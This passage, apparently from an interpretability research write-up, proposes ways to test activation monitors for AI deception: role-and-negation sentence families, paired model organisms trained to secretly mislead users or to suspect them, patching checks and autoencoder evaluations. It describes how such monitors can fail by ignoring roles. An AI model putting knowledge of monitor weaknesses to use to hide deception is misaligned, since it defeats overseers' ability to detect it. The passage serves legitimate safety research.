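A better test could start with families of four sentences that cross role with negation: the model deceives the user, the user deceives the model, and the negation of each. The monitor should fire only on the first. A monitor that never fires is right in three cases out of four. A monitor that detects "not" but ignores roles does equally well, since it errs only on "the user deceives the model". Scoring sentences individually would therefore overrate both monitors, so a family should count as correct only if all four answers are right. As with other minimal pairs, both versions have to be plausible. The test should also use participants and verbs that were absent from the monitor's training, because Dawlah and colleagues' probes failed on new ones.

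Testing whether a monitor can detect attitudes requires cases in which the text doesn't reveal the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a model trained to pursue a hidden aim, which researchers can use to check a monitor's output. To test whether a monitor can distinguish roles, researchers would need at least two such models, one that secretly misleads its users and one that has learned to suspect its users of misleading it. Both should hold conversations on the same topics, including some about fictional deception. If another model can tell the two apart from the transcripts alone, the monitor's success would show little about the activations.

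When an edit along a fitted direction doesn't change the model's answer, researchers also need to check that an edit at that location could have changed it. Dawlah and colleagues suggest replacing the activation with the one from the sentence with reversed roles. If that doesn't change the answer either, the first failure is no evidence that the direction is irrelevant. A network can spread a binding over several tokens, so the replacement may have to cover all of them.

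To test an autoencoder, researchers could give a judge the descriptions of both sentences in a pair and ask the judge to match each description to its sentence. They could then swap the roles in a description and check whether the reconstruction moves towards the activation of the reversed sentence. They should use a second reconstructor, trained separately, to rule out private codes. Dawlah and colleagues name a comparison with autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT as a next step, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already released an autoencoder for that model.
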